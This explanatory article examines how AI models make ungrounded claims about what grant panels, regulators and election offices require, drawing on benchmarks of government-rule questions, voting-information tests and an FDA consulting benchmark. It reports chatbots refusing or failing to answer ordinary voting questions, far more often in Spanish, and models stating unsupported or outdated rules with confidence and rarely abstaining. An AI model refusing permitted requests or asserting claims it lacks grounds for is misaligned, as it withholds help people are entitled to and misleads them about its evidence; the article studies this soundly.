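# Invented claims by AI models about what regulators, journals and grant panels want

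## What is an ungrounded claim about a gatekeeper?

A gatekeeper is any person or body whose approval an applicant needs, such as a regulator, journal, grant panel or certifier. Applicants now ask AI models what gatekeepers will want, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce fluent claims about what inspectors expect or reviewers dislike. Such a claim is ungrounded if the speaker lacks adequate evidence for it, even if it is true. Researchers have tested models on official rules and on predicting decisions, but no published test appears to count ungrounded claims about gatekeepers directly, so any estimate of how common they are must be inferred from those tests.

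Suppose a biologist is writing her first application for an R01, the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Her draft has four aims, the project's separate objectives, and she asks a model whether to change anything before she submits. The answer is: "The Research Strategy section can run to 12 pages. You'll get the reviewers' written critiques about 30 days after the panel meets. Reviewers dislike proposals with more than three aims, so cut the fourth. With three focused aims, NIH should fund this one." The tone is the same throughout, but each sentence would need very different evidence to support it.

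### Four kinds of statement in one answer

The 12 pages are a written rule, a requirement that the gatekeeper has published. The published text grounds it, and anyone can check it in a minute. NIH's *Page Limits*, a web page last updated in June 2026, allows 12 pages for the Research Strategy of an R01 and one page for the Specific Aims. The instructions in a particular funding announcement override the general guide, and a notice in the NIH Guide overrides both, so the biologist has to check the announcement she is answering. If the table on the web page, the announcement and related notices give no limit, applicants can assume there is none, but they have no comparable source for what reviewers like.

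The 30 days are a procedural fact, meaning a practical detail of applying, such as a deadline, fee, form or filing address. A current official page or a reply from the office concerned grounds this kind of fact. According to NIAID's *Grant stage indicator*, a guide from NIH's institute for allergy and infectious diseases, scores appear within three business days of the meeting, and the summary statement, which contains the critiques, follows within about 30 days. The National Library of Medicine (NLM), also part of NIH, tells its applicants to expect a written evaluation after about four weeks. Both sources support the model's second sentence.

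"Reviewers dislike proposals with more than three aims" is a behavioural claim. It describes how a gatekeeper tends to act or what it prefers, beyond its written rules. In this case, the page limits restrict the length of the aims section, not the number of aims. Several kinds of evidence could ground such a claim, and they differ a lot in strength.

Decision statistics are probably the best of them. In *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes*, Eblen, Wagner and colleagues (2016) analysed 123,707 R01-type applications that NIH reviewed in fiscal years 2010 to 2013. Reviewers had scored each one from 1 (best) to 9 on five criteria: Significance, Investigators, Innovation, Approach and Environment. The Approach score, which covers the research plan and methods, predicted funding best. After adjusting for the other criteria, an application one point better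 on Approach had 6.2 times the odds of funding, compared with 2.1 times for Significance. "NIH panels weigh the approach more heavily than anything else" was therefore a well-grounded behavioural claim, at least for those years. It doesn't help the biologist much, though, because an Approach score is itself a reviewer's judgement and the study did not count aims.

Reviews can also serve as evidence. *Answers for Applicants*, from the NIH Center for Scientific Review, which organises review panels, lists the problems that reviewers cite most often, including an unfocused research plan and an "unrealistically large amount of work proposed". This comes closest to what the model told the biologist, and an honest adviser could repeat it. But the list does not support a limit of three aims. Four small aims may be less work than two big ones, and the list does not show how often funded applications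 drew the same complaints.

First-hand experience is another source of evidence. For its *Insider's Guide to Peer Review for Applicants* (2017), the same office asked current and recent chairs of study sections, as NIH calls its review panels, what makes an application competitive. Neuronline's *Center for Scientific Review Chairs Relay Their Experience* gives similar advice from six former chairs, including the remark that it is "a real turn-off" to read a rehash of an earlier project with a new tissue. That remark is good evidence of what annoyed at least one chair but thin evidence about reviewers in general, because the applications in the Eblen study went through more than 300 review groups.

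To check a behavioural claim, the biologist has to find out what it is based on and whether that source covers her question. She can also show her aims page to someone who has sat on a study section, as the chairs recommend. She will get only one person's opinion, but it will be an informed one, unlike the model's claim.

The last sentence of the answer, that NIH should fund this one, is a forecast of one decision. The natural starting point is the base rate, the share of all such applications that succeed. NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) gives 5,471 awards for 42,022 R01-equivalent applications, or 13.0%. The rate was 18.7% a year earlier and 21.6% in 2023, so a forecaster who still used the 2023 figure would overstate the average applicant's chances by about two thirds.

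A prediction can improve on the base rate only by using some feature of the particular application that separates winners from losers, and such features are hard to find before the review. Eblen and colleagues built one version of their statistical model without the criterion scores, using only characteristics such as career stage, institution and whether the application was new or a renewal. It predicted 80.7% of outcomes correctly, but predicting rejection for every application would have been right about 81% of the time. It identified only 9.6% of the applications that won funding, while a version that used the criterion scores identified 66.0%. An applicant asking for advice does not have those scores yet. A language model can read the proposal itself, which the statistical model could not, but whether that helps is a separate empirical question. Even a good score does not guarantee funding,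 because awards also depend on available funds, the funder's priorities and the balance of its portfolio, as NLM explains.

Before the decision, the biologist can check the forecast only by comparing it with the base rate and asking how the forecaster's earlier predictions turned out. Even after the decision, a single rejection would not show that a forecast of, say, 30% had been wrong.

### Ungrounded is not the same as false

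If NIH reviewers really do dislike a fourth aim, the model's third sentence is true, but it is still ungrounded if nothing the model had to go on supports it. The mathematician and philosopher William Kingdon Clifford made the classic version of this point in his 1877 essay "The Ethics of Belief". A shipowner stifles his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea, sincerely convinced that it is sound. When it sinks, Clifford still holds him responsible for the deaths, because the evidence he had gave him "no right to believe" that the ship was safe. Clifford then changes the story so that the ship arrives safely, and says the owner is just as guilty. Readers can reject that moral verdict and still accept the distinction between whether a belief is true and whether the evidence someone had entitled them to hold it.

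Ordinary grant advice shows that the two can come apart in the harmless direction as well. Wisdom, Riley and Myers (2015), in *Recommendations for Writing Successful Grant Proposals*, reviewed 53 articles of advice for academic medical staff and extracted 445 separate recommendations. Generally the articles did not present their advice as based on evidence, and called it "lessons learned", "tips" or even "trade secrets". One article was an exception: it drew on a review of 66 NIH applications to a single study section. Its recommendations were not substantially different from the rest. So the tips may well be sound, although agreement with one small sample from one panel is weak support. (On the number of aims, incidentally, the articles recommend two to four, and the biologist's draft would have passed.)

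Missing support matters even when the advice is right, partly because people assume that speakers have evidence for what they say. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation relies on shared maxims, one of which is not to say anything for which you lack sufficient evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* (2007) gives the example of someone who, asked where John spends the summer, replies "Somewhere in Canada". The listener assumes that the speaker is cooperative and would have been more specific if the evidence had allowed it, and concludes that the speaker does not know the place. Conversely, an applicant who hears a specific answer, such as "more than three aims", may conclude that the speaker has grounds for the number three. If the speaker has none, the applicant is misled about the evidence, even if the claim about reviewers is true.

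That false belief matters because the biologist presumably had a scientific reason for her fourth aim and must now weigh it against the reviewers' supposed dislike. If the claim had come from data, she could ask how large the effect was and which panels and years it covered. She might learn that the penalty is slight and keep the aim. With only the phrase "reviewers dislike", she can't judge how much weight to give the claim, and she is likely to treat a faint tendency as a rule.

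### Hallucination, calibration and abstention

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Definitions vary on whether "unsupported" is enough. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write of plausible yet incorrect statements, which would exclude a guess about reviewers that happened to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) adopts a common division between factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable knowledge of the world, and faithfulness errors, which involve the user's instructions or source material. The claim about three aims doesn't fit either category well. If nobody has measured what reviewers think of a fourth aim, the claim conflicts with no verifiable knowledge, and the biologist supplied no document that it could misreport. Shao (2025), in *New sources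 of inaccuracy?*, notes that AI tools often give answers even on topics that lack a credible ground truth, which fits this case fairly well.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the speaker is right. Suppose a model gives each of twenty grant applicants an 80% chance of success. If it is well calibrated, about sixteen will succeed. If only three do, which is close to what we would expect from NIH's 2025 success rate, the actual rate is 15% and the model is overconfident by 65 percentage points. Good calibration does not guarantee useful advice. A model that gave all twenty a 13% chance would be nearly perfectly calibrated but would help none of them decide what to change.

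Models tend to be overconfident on quiz-style questions, where researchers have an answer key. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a test in which models rated the probability of each of four mutually exclusive answers to a question. The ratings should add up to 100%, but the average total was always higher, and it reached roughly 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own. People are less overconfident on at least some tasks. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), human participants overestimated their own accuracy by only 4% on average, far less than any model of comparable accuracy. That models are also overconfident in claims about gatekeepers is a reasonable inference, but researchers can't directly score the calibration of a claim like "reviewers dislike a fourth aim", because it contains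 no probability and has no answer key.

Even a well-calibrated model does not necessarily leave its user well informed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out that calibration is a property of a model's internal probabilities, which the user does not see. In the experiments of *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), models' internal confidence was a much better guide to the likelihood of a correct answer than the judgments of people who read the models' standard explanations. On multiple-choice questions, those people mostly erred by trusting the answers too much.

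Abstention means declining to answer or saying that the answer is not known. A model can abstain on only part of a reply. The model could have given the biologist the page limit and the 30 days and abstained on the rest. Kalai and colleagues argue that current training and scoring reward guessing instead. Experiments on abstention usually use questions with known answers, so that researchers can tell whether the model was right to abstain. But for many behavioural claims, the model should abstain because no one knows the answer, which also means no one can mark a guess wrong.

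### Why these claims are hard to catch

An ungrounded claim about a gatekeeper is harder to check than an invented citation. Fabricated references have turned up in legal filings, as Shao recounts, and they are embarrassing because anyone can search for the case and find that it does not exist. There is no equivalent document to look up for "reviewers dislike proposals with more than three aims". The sentence is a generic, a generalisation with no stated quantity, so it allows exceptions. A colleague's winning an R01 with five aims does not disprove it, because the sentence doesn't specify "all reviewers" or even "most".

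Feedback from the gatekeeper seldom helps. According to NIAID, a summary statement contains the assigned reviewers' critiques and a brief summary of the discussion. All of this concerns the proposal the panel received, so if the biologist deletes her fourth aim, no reviewer will write that it would have won them over. Many applicants get less feedback than this, because panels discuss only the stronger applications. In the Eblen data, 42% of applications were not discussed and so received no overall score.

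Bad advice is also hard to detect because most applications are rejected anyway. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that cutting the fourth aim lowers an applicant's chance from 13% to 10%. Of a hundred people who follow the advice, ninety fail instead of eighty-seven. Three of them lost a grant because of the advice, but none of the ninety can tell whether she is one of the three. Success is hard to interpret too. Eblen and colleagues found that NIH funded 11.2% of initial submissions and 30.6% of first resubmissions. An applicant who fails, follows a model's advice and resubmits may well do better the second time and credit the model, when the cause may be that she answered her reviewers' criticisms or that weaker applicants had given up.

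### Human advisers and the case record

These problems predate AI. People wrote the 53 articles that Wisdom, Riley and Myers reviewed, and human advice can circulate for decades. AMRF's *Help with grant writing* (2023), a reading list from a New Zealand medical research funder, still includes a guide to grantsmanship from 1997.

Some human advisers can draw on a body of applications whose contents and outcomes they know. *An NIH Reviewer Offers Grant Writing Tips*, in The Scientist, presents its tips as drawn from its writer's experience of reviewing hundreds of grants for federal agencies, so a reader knows roughly how far to trust them. A university grants office may have better evidence, because NIH lets an institution's signing officials see scores and summary statements, including earlier ones. An office that keeps track of these can compare failed and successful applications quantitatively.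 A general-purpose model has probably absorbed more grant advice than any consultant, but unless someone connects it to such records, it may have no failed applications to compare with successful ones.

A case record can also become outdated. NIH's *Simplifying Review of Research Project Grant Applications* introduced a new framework for most research project grants with due dates from 25 January 2025. Significance and Innovation now share a single score, and reviewers judge investigators and environment only for sufficiency, so the scoring patterns of 2010 to 2013 may no longer hold. *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), from AAMC, the association of US medical colleges, reports that the number of research project grants fell in fiscal year 2025 and again in 2026. It also reports that awards came later in the year, although monthly award counts had long given institutions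 a good benchmark. A grants officer whose cases all date from before 2025 has real evidence, but it comes from a time when panels followed different rules and applicants had better odds.

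## How often do models get official rules and procedures wrong?

NIH's own pages confirm the page limit and the 30-day wait in the biologist's answer. Researchers can write thousands of questions about rules like these and mark a model's replies against the official answers. In tests from 2026, the best recent models got something wrong or left something out in about a tenth of their answers, and the weakest did so in just over half. In the only test that also gave the model the correct official page to read, nearly all of the wrong answers became right, but behavioural claims usually have no such page.

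### 4,097 questions with a known answer

*CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten search agents, which are language models that can search the web before they answer. Three experts with public-sector experience picked 576 official web pages from Canada, the United States and Australia. The pages were split equally among federal, state or provincial, and local bodies, and among four subjects: public order and safety, economic affairs, health, and social protection. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted multiple-choice questions from each page. Two researchers checked all 4,354 drafts against the source pages and kept the 4,097 that both accepted.

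One of the questions asks how a person can get a Nationally Coordinated Criminal History Check in Australia. Of the eight options, the two correct ones are applying through an accredited body and applying through an Australian police agency. One of the wrong options is applying directly to the ACIC, the agency whose website describes the check. The ACIC does not take applications from individuals, although the option sounds sensible.

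To score, a model has to pick both correct options and nothing else. Eight options allow 255 possible selections, so a blind guess almost never succeeds, but an answer that is half right earns nothing. Each model could run up to three rounds of searches and fetch at most ten pages, all through the same search service. These are the results, with the share of questions on which each model searched at all:

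| Model | Correct | Searched, all questions | Searched, federal | Searched, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.3% | 62.4% | 41.1% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 69.8% | 40.4% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 68.5% | 47.4% | 19.1% | 81.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | at least 99% | at least 99% | at least 99% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.4% | 13.5% | 5.0% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 60.2% | 22.7% | 9.0% | 42.9% |
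| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.2% | 69.1% | 41.7% | 91.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 55.3% | 75.0% | 57.2% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.1% | at least 99% | at least 99% | at least 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | at least 99% | at least 99% | at least 99% |

Five people who could use any search engine and take as long as they liked averaged 92.67% on 150 of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.33% on the same 150. The five were volunteers from the researchers' own circles, so their average is a poor guide to how a hurried applicant would do, but it does show that a patient person could find most of the answers online.

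Search raised accuracy by 10.0 percentage points on average, apparently because the models could choose and revise their own queries. When Liu and colleagues instead ran each question through the search engine once and pasted in the top three results, accuracy rose by less than one point over answering from memory. Models that searched more often were not necessarily more accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched practically every time and ranked last in accuracy, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first and answered more than a third of the questions from memory.

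A model that searches selectively has to judge when its memory is good enough. Most of the models could do this to some extent. Of the seven that left enough questions unsearched to measure, six did better on those questions than on the whole set with search switched off. But their judgement was far from reliable. GPT-5.4 gave wrong answers to 31.6% of the questions it didn't search.

### Where the wrong answers come from

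Liu and colleagues also sorted every wrong answer by cause. When a model got a question wrong, such as the police-check question, they ran the same model again with search switched off and the correct official page in its prompt. If it still answered wrongly, they called the error a comprehension failure, because the model had the text and could not use it.

If the model now answers correctly, they check the log of the original attempt to see what went wrong. If the log contains no search, the model relied on memory, and the error is a search bypass. If the model searched but never fetched the correct page, the error is a retrieval failure. If it fetched the page and still answered wrongly, the error is a grounding failure. Every wrong answer gets exactly one of the four labels.

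Search bypass accounted for 34.5% of errors and retrieval failure for 37.6%. The researchers call this combined 72.1% retrieval-bound, meaning that the model answered without the right page but could answer correctly once it had the page. Roughly a quarter of errors were grounding failures. Supplying the correct page repaired at least 95% of every model's wrong answers, and the rest, between 2.3% and 4.8%, were comprehension failures. For an applicant with a question about a written rule, pasting the gatekeeper's own page into the prompt will probably help more than switching to a better model.

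The 72.1% needs some care, partly because it is an unweighted average of ten models' percentages, which range from 48.9% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 92.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. Liu and colleagues contrast retrieval-bound causes with gaps in what the models know, but a search bypass involves both, since the model relied on its memory and its memory was wrong. The line between retrieval and grounding failures is also a little arbitrary. If a model found the same rule on a different official page and misread it, the error would count as a retrieval failure because the model never fetched the page that the question came from.

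Exact matching probably makes some errors look worse than they are. In one comprehension failure, the question was when a child at secondary school can still qualify for Australia's Child Care Subsidy. The page says that the child must need supervision and be either 13 or under, or 14 to 18 with a disability. GPT-5.4 repeated this rule correctly in its explanation, then picked "aged 13–18 years and needs supervision" instead of the option for children of 13 or under. A parent who read the explanation would have learned the right rule. (A parent who read only the choice would not.)

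### Worse answers about smaller bodies

Averaged over the ten models, accuracy was 65.6% on federal questions, 62.6% on state and provincial ones and 56.7% on local ones. The 8.9-point gap between federal and local questions is about twice the gap between the best country, the United States (63.4%), and the worst, Canada (59.1%). It appeared even though the models that search selectively searched much more often on local questions. GPT-5.2 Chat's search rate, for instance, rose from 19.1% to 81.1%.

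Models differ widely in how they handle local questions compared with federal ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.5 points lower on local questions, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.9 points higher. Liu and colleagues suggest that local sources are sparse in the text models learn from, which fits the theory that models guess most about rare facts. They also suggest that GPT models maintained their scores because they searched much more on local questions. They did not test either explanation. The second can't be the full explanation, because Claude Haiku 4.5 searched almost every time at both levels and still scored lower on local questions.

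Older models showed a similar pattern with US federal court cases. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 and other models of that period, and found that they hallucinated more about cases from district courts, the lowest level, than about Supreme Court cases. Those models are long out of date, so their error rates are only of historical interest.

Applicants often deal with small gatekeepers, such as a county licensing office or a town's planning board. None of these tests included specialist journals or family foundations, which are not government bodies. But if accuracy is lower for local rules because of thin coverage, a model's accuracy on the submission rules of such a journal or foundation is probably closer to the local figure than to the federal one. A city's own chatbot can also get rules wrong, as New York's MyCity did when it gave business owners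 illegal advice.

### Marking answers in prose

Real applicants ask a question in their own words, without eight options to choose from, and get back several paragraphs that are partly right and partly wrong. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tried to mark answers of this kind in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*. Their dataset, CitizenQuery-UK, has 22,066 question-and-answer pairs about British government services. Qwen 2.5, a model from Alibaba, wrote the questions and answers from the text of gov.uk, the UK government's website, and imitated the style of people who ask for advice on Reddit. Eleven models then answered the questions without web search. The published results cover 7,355 of the pairs, but only 500 for the four ChatGPT models.

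The scoring adapts FActScore, a method that breaks a long answer into single claims and checks them one at a time. It works like this:

1. A small classifier looks for abstentions, which go into a separate count and get no accuracy score. An answer with a disclaimer still counts as an answer.
2. A language model splits the reference answer into separate facts. Call their number K.
3. The same language model splits the tested model's answer into separate claims, and then checks whether the reference supports each one.
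4. Precision is the share of the claims that the reference supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, with a ceiling of 1.
5. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose the reference has 10 facts about booking a driving theory test, and a model makes 16 claims, 8 of which the reference supports. Precision is 8/16, or 0.5, and recall is 8/10, or 0.8. The score is then 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.62. The 8 unsupported claims lower the score even if they are true, because the judge checks claims only against the reference.

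When the models saw no sample answers first, average scores ran from 0.745 for Kimi-K2-Instruct to 0.873 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had come last in CIVI. The two tests differ in country, use of search and how strictly they score partly right answers, so it would be rash to assume that a ranking from one applies to the other.

A score of 0.873 also doesn't mean "87% correct". Claude Haiku 4.5 made on average 16.6 more claims per answer than the reference had facts. To reach that score, on average at least 77% of its claims must have been judged supported, which is probably more claims than a reference of about 500 characters could support. Repetition explains part of this, as Majithia and colleagues found repeated material in the longest answers. The judge, a small model (Llama 3.1 8B), may also have accepted some unsupported claims, although its verdicts agreed well with those of people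 on a sample of 100 outputs.

The spread of the scores matters more to a user than the average. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median of 0.956 and a mean of 0.810, with a standard deviation of 0.33. More than half of its answers were close to perfect, but a minority were bad enough to pull the mean about 15 points below the median. All eleven models showed this pattern to some degree. Someone who has received several good answers from such a model has little reason to doubt the next one, even though it may be bad.

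The models hardly ever abstained. Rates ranged from 0% for Qwen3-32B to 1.37% for Kimi-K2-Instruct. The classifier wrongly flags about 0.67% of valid answers as abstentions, so most of the rates are about what we would see if the models never abstained. Every question in this test can be answered from gov.uk, so a fully informed model should answer them all. These models were not fully informed, but Kimi-K2-Instruct, which had the lowest average score, still answered more than 98% of the questions.

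Asking for shorter answers may cut substance as well as padding. Majithia and colleagues repeated the test after showing the models three sample exchanges. Six models then made fewer claims per answer, and five of those six scored lower.

### Voting rules and newer models

Voters face much the same problem as applicants. They have to register by a deadline and bring the right document, and the rules differ by state and change between elections. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, several groups tested chatbots on these rules, including some models newer than those in CIVI.

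The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI platforms, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. NPR covered the test in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). The nonprofit's founder gives the figures in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics contained outdated or inaccurate information, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers on voting contained an error of this kind, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

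The rate for Claude is open to dispute. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, Anthropic said that some safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers reached Claude partly through its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found those answers similar to ones from the website. The questions came from Google's autocomplete suggestions and concerned closely fought races, so the sample doesn't represent what voters ask in general. But the 13.9% covers only errors in what an answer stated, so an answer that left out a required step could still pass.

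These platforms also declined far more often than the models in CitizenQuery-UK. Gardner reports that voting questions in English got a refusal, an error or no answer 14% of the time, compared with 32% for the same questions in Spanish. The official answer is the same in both languages, so a lack of information about the rule cannot explain many of these non-answers. Some of the refusals may come from the election policies that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had published.

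de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, counted omissions as well. In June 2026 they put 15 voter questions for each of ten states to six models with web search on, and compared the answers with ones they had compiled from official sources. In English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% were correct at the core but incomplete or unclear, in a way that could cost someone a vote. About 6% were outdated, and about 6% were plainly inaccurate.

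That last category is the closest any of these tests comes to measuring invented gatekeeper demands. It includes answers that invent a requirement, deadline, document or contact, but also answers that contradict the official source, so at most about 6% of the English answers invented a requirement. The figure could easily be different elsewhere. The researchers ran each question only once, and they chose the ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, which makes errors more likely.

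GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while the other four models scored between 61% and 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of those four, scored 64%, close to its 63% in CIVI. Relative to Sonnet, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did much better than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash had in CIVI. The difference may reflect real progress, but Claude Haiku 4.5 went from last place in one test to first in another, so comparing scores across tests may be unreliable. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google AI before the same midterms, also found that accuracy was improving, although answers remained incomplete and inconsistent.

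Some errors come from applying a real rule too broadly. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable. But where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several models answered as if one nation's rule applied in all four. A model could mislead a grant applicant in the same way by presenting one institute's page limit as every funder's rule.

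### From written rules to preferences

All of these tests ask about written rules and procedural facts. CIVI comes closest to asking about behaviour, with some questions on how a service operates or how an agency measures its performance, but those answers also come from an official page. None of the tests measures the error rate for claims like "reviewers dislike a fourth aim", and it would be a mistake to apply their error rates to such claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 22% of its CIVI answers wrong, but we can't tell from that how many of its claims about reviewers are wrong, let alone how many are ungrounded.

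The test formats would mostly miss claims about how officials behave. A model that picks from eight options cannot add such a claim, but a model answering questions in CitizenQuery-UK can. For example, it might answer a question about late tax returns correctly, then add that the tax office is usually lenient the first time. The judge would mark the added claim as unsupported because the reference doesn't mention leniency, but it would do the same with a true, well-documented fact that the reference left out. Majithia and colleagues did not separate these two kinds of claim. The models made between 5 and 17 more claims per answer than the reference had facts, and many of those extra claims, or none, could be about how officials behave.

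CIVI's most encouraging result, that supplying the correct page repaired nearly every error, probably doesn't carry over either. There may be no correct page on how many aims reviewers will tolerate. A search agent that looks for one will more likely find articles of grant advice, and it may repeat their tips with a link. The link would show where a tip came from without making it any better grounded.

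Models may well be just as ready to answer questions about what regulators, journals and grant panels want, although this is an inference. In CitizenQuery-UK, models almost never declined to answer, even when their answers were badly wrong. In CIVI, GPT-5.4 often relied on memory when its memory was wrong. The questions in both tests had published answers. If models seldom decline when they don't know a published answer, there is little reason to expect them to decline more often when no answer has been published. The fall in accuracy for local bodies also supports this inference, since the habits of a particular review panel are probably even less well documented than a town's fees. Questions about preferences may still draw more hedging than questions about fees, because they sound more like matters of opinion. The tests included no such questions, so they can't rule this out.

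## Can models judge what a regulator or certifier will demand?

Written rules rarely specify how much evidence a regulator will accept as enough, so applicants want advice on what its reviewers will require. In the closest published test of such advice, the best AI model agreed with an experienced consultant on just under three-quarters of multiple-choice questions. But nobody checked the consultant's answers against the regulator's decisions, so the test doesn't measure how often the models were wrong about the regulator. There appears to be no similar test for certifiers.

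### A test built from one consultant's advice

Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get medical software through review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It published the results of its benchmark, *Can AI Replace a Consultant?* (2026), in July and updated them in October. Yujan Shrestha of Innolitics drew more than 1,200 questions from 15 years of consulting. Each question describes a client's situation and offers four options that all sound defensible. The correct answer is the position Shrestha takes in practice.

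The firm also tunes models to follow its advice, so it kept 172 questions out of that work and used only those for scoring. Models that write text faced them in two formats:

- In the multiple-choice task, the model picks one of the four options. Fifteen models that Innolitics added in October return only a choice, with no text, so they took only this task.
- In the free-text task, the model writes a recommendation without seeing any options. Three AI judges compare it with Shrestha's position, and the majority decides. Some of the judges are also contestants.

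According to Innolitics, models can often recognise an answer in a list even when they would not have produced it unprompted. Applicants usually ask open questions, so the multiple-choice scores probably overstate how well the models would answer them. When expensive mistakes are weighted more heavily, the best unmodified model's multiple-choice score falls to 57%.

### The models miss the same questions

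Innolitics compared 22 unmodified models question by question. All 22 matched Shrestha's answer on 69 of the 172 questions (40%), and none matched it on 31 (18%). If each model were right two-thirds of the time and their errors were independent, the chance of all 22 missing a given question would be about one in 31 billion. Some questions are harder than others, which would produce some clustering, but the models' answers clearly reflect similar standards for good advice.

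This makes a second opinion from another model less useful than it seems. A majority vote of the 22 scored 66%, below the best single model. Even someone who could always spot the right answer when any model gave it would reach only 82%. When Shrestha (2026) first published *Can AI Replace a Consultant?* in July, with 18 models, all of them missed 33 questions and the vote scored 65%. The extra models changed very little. (Agreement between models also misleads some methods of detecting errors.)

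Innolitics thinks the models share the same misses because they learn from webinars, guidance summaries and consultants' blog posts, and so give the industry's average answer, which it considers too cautious. That is plausible, but the results would look much the same if Shrestha's own views were unusual. Other experienced consultants would have to take the test to tell these explanations apart, and Innolitics reports no human scores. The firm suspects that much of the industry would give answers closer to the unmodified models' than to its answer key.

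The best tuned model reached 83% on multiple choice, which shows that a model can learn much of what Shrestha would say but doesn't show that it has learned what FDA would do.

### Five expensive disagreements

Innolitics published five questions in full, with its estimates of what the wrong answer would cost. A person-month is one person working full-time for a month.

| Question | Shrestha's answer | Models' usual answer | Estimated cost of the models' answer | Runs that matched |
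|---|---|---|---|---|
| What if FDA rejects a product's diagnostic cut-off values? | Drop them and show only the measurement | Pay for clinical studies to support them | 12–18 months, 20 person-months | 2 of 30 |
| Must a company clear both its capture device and the AI software that uses it? | No, define the regulated product as software only | Yes, submit both | 6–12 months, 10 person-months | 0 of 35 |
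| How many test cases do several imaging algorithms need? | Start with about 250 | Work it out from a statistical plan | 4–8 months, 5 person-months | 0 of 24 |
| Must people who check extracted data be licensed clinicians? | No, submit as is | Ask FDA, or redo the check with clinicians | 4–6 months, 8 person-months (for the redo) | 0 of 36 |
| Must every reader in an imaging study be board certified? | Yes | No, if they are qualified and represent the users | 6–9 months, 8 person-months | 0 of 26 |

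These five questions are not typical, because the firm chose ones that nearly every model missed and that were expensive to get wrong. The costs are its own estimates, and it cites no cases to support them. The counts are also a little unclear, because Innolitics gives 2 in 151 as the total for unmodified models but says the two matches on the first question came after "alignment", its word for tuning.

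### Must the checkers be licensed clinicians?

In the fourth question, a client's device uses a language model to extract data. Medical students and graduate-level analysts checked whether the extraction was correct. The client then asked FDA for comments through a Pre-Submission, a formal request for feedback before applying, and FDA objected that the checkers were not licensed clinicians. The client thinks the task needs no medical expertise but worries that FDA will insist. The options, in short, are:

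- A. Submit the existing validation, and bring in clinicians only if FDA explicitly insists.
- B. Redo it with licensed specialists, because FDA judges clinical software against clinicians' authority and may otherwise reject the application.
- C. Redo it with licensed clinicians, and treat the feedback as FDA's definitive expectation.
- D. Ask for another meeting, show FDA the error rates and negotiate who may do the checking.

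Shrestha chooses A, while the models split between C and D. Innolitics estimates that redoing the work would take four to six months and eight person-months of clinicians' time. Shrestha rejects D because asking could turn a soft objection into a binding requirement. Innolitics doesn't estimate the consequences of that, so its figures for redoing the work don't apply to the models that chose D.

FDA's guidance *Requests for Feedback and Meetings for Medical Device Submissions* (2025) answers part of the question. FDA states there that applicants do not have to resolve the issues it raises in a Pre-Submission, but that a later application should explain why they chose a different approach or left an issue open. Option A is therefore allowed, although it leaves out the explanation. Option C wrongly treats the feedback as definitive, so the models that chose it made a mistake about FDA rather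 than merely disagreeing with a consultant.

The client can't learn from the guidance whether reviewers will accept the students' work. On that question, option A relies on a claim about reviewers' behaviour, that the objection "likely reflected unread material", meaning that FDA's staff probably hadn't read what the client sent. Shrestha may have seen this happen many times, but Innolitics offers no evidence for it. A reader can no more check that claim than a model's claim that reviewers dislike a fourth aim. The warning against asking is also a claim about behaviour. FDA views its own programme more favourably, and writes that early feedback may shorten total review times.

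The best choice depends on how likely FDA is to insist that the validation be redone. Suppose that redoing it takes five months, and that doing so in the middle of a review adds another three (an invented figure). Redoing it now delays the company by five months whatever FDA thinks. Submitting as is causes no delay if FDA accepts the work and an eight-month delay if it doesn't. On average, submitting as is saves time if the chance that FDA insists is below five in eight, or 62.5%. Nobody has published that probability. Even with the same estimate, a start-up that couldn't survive an eight-month delay might sensibly choose differently from a large company.

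### A question on which the models were too lax

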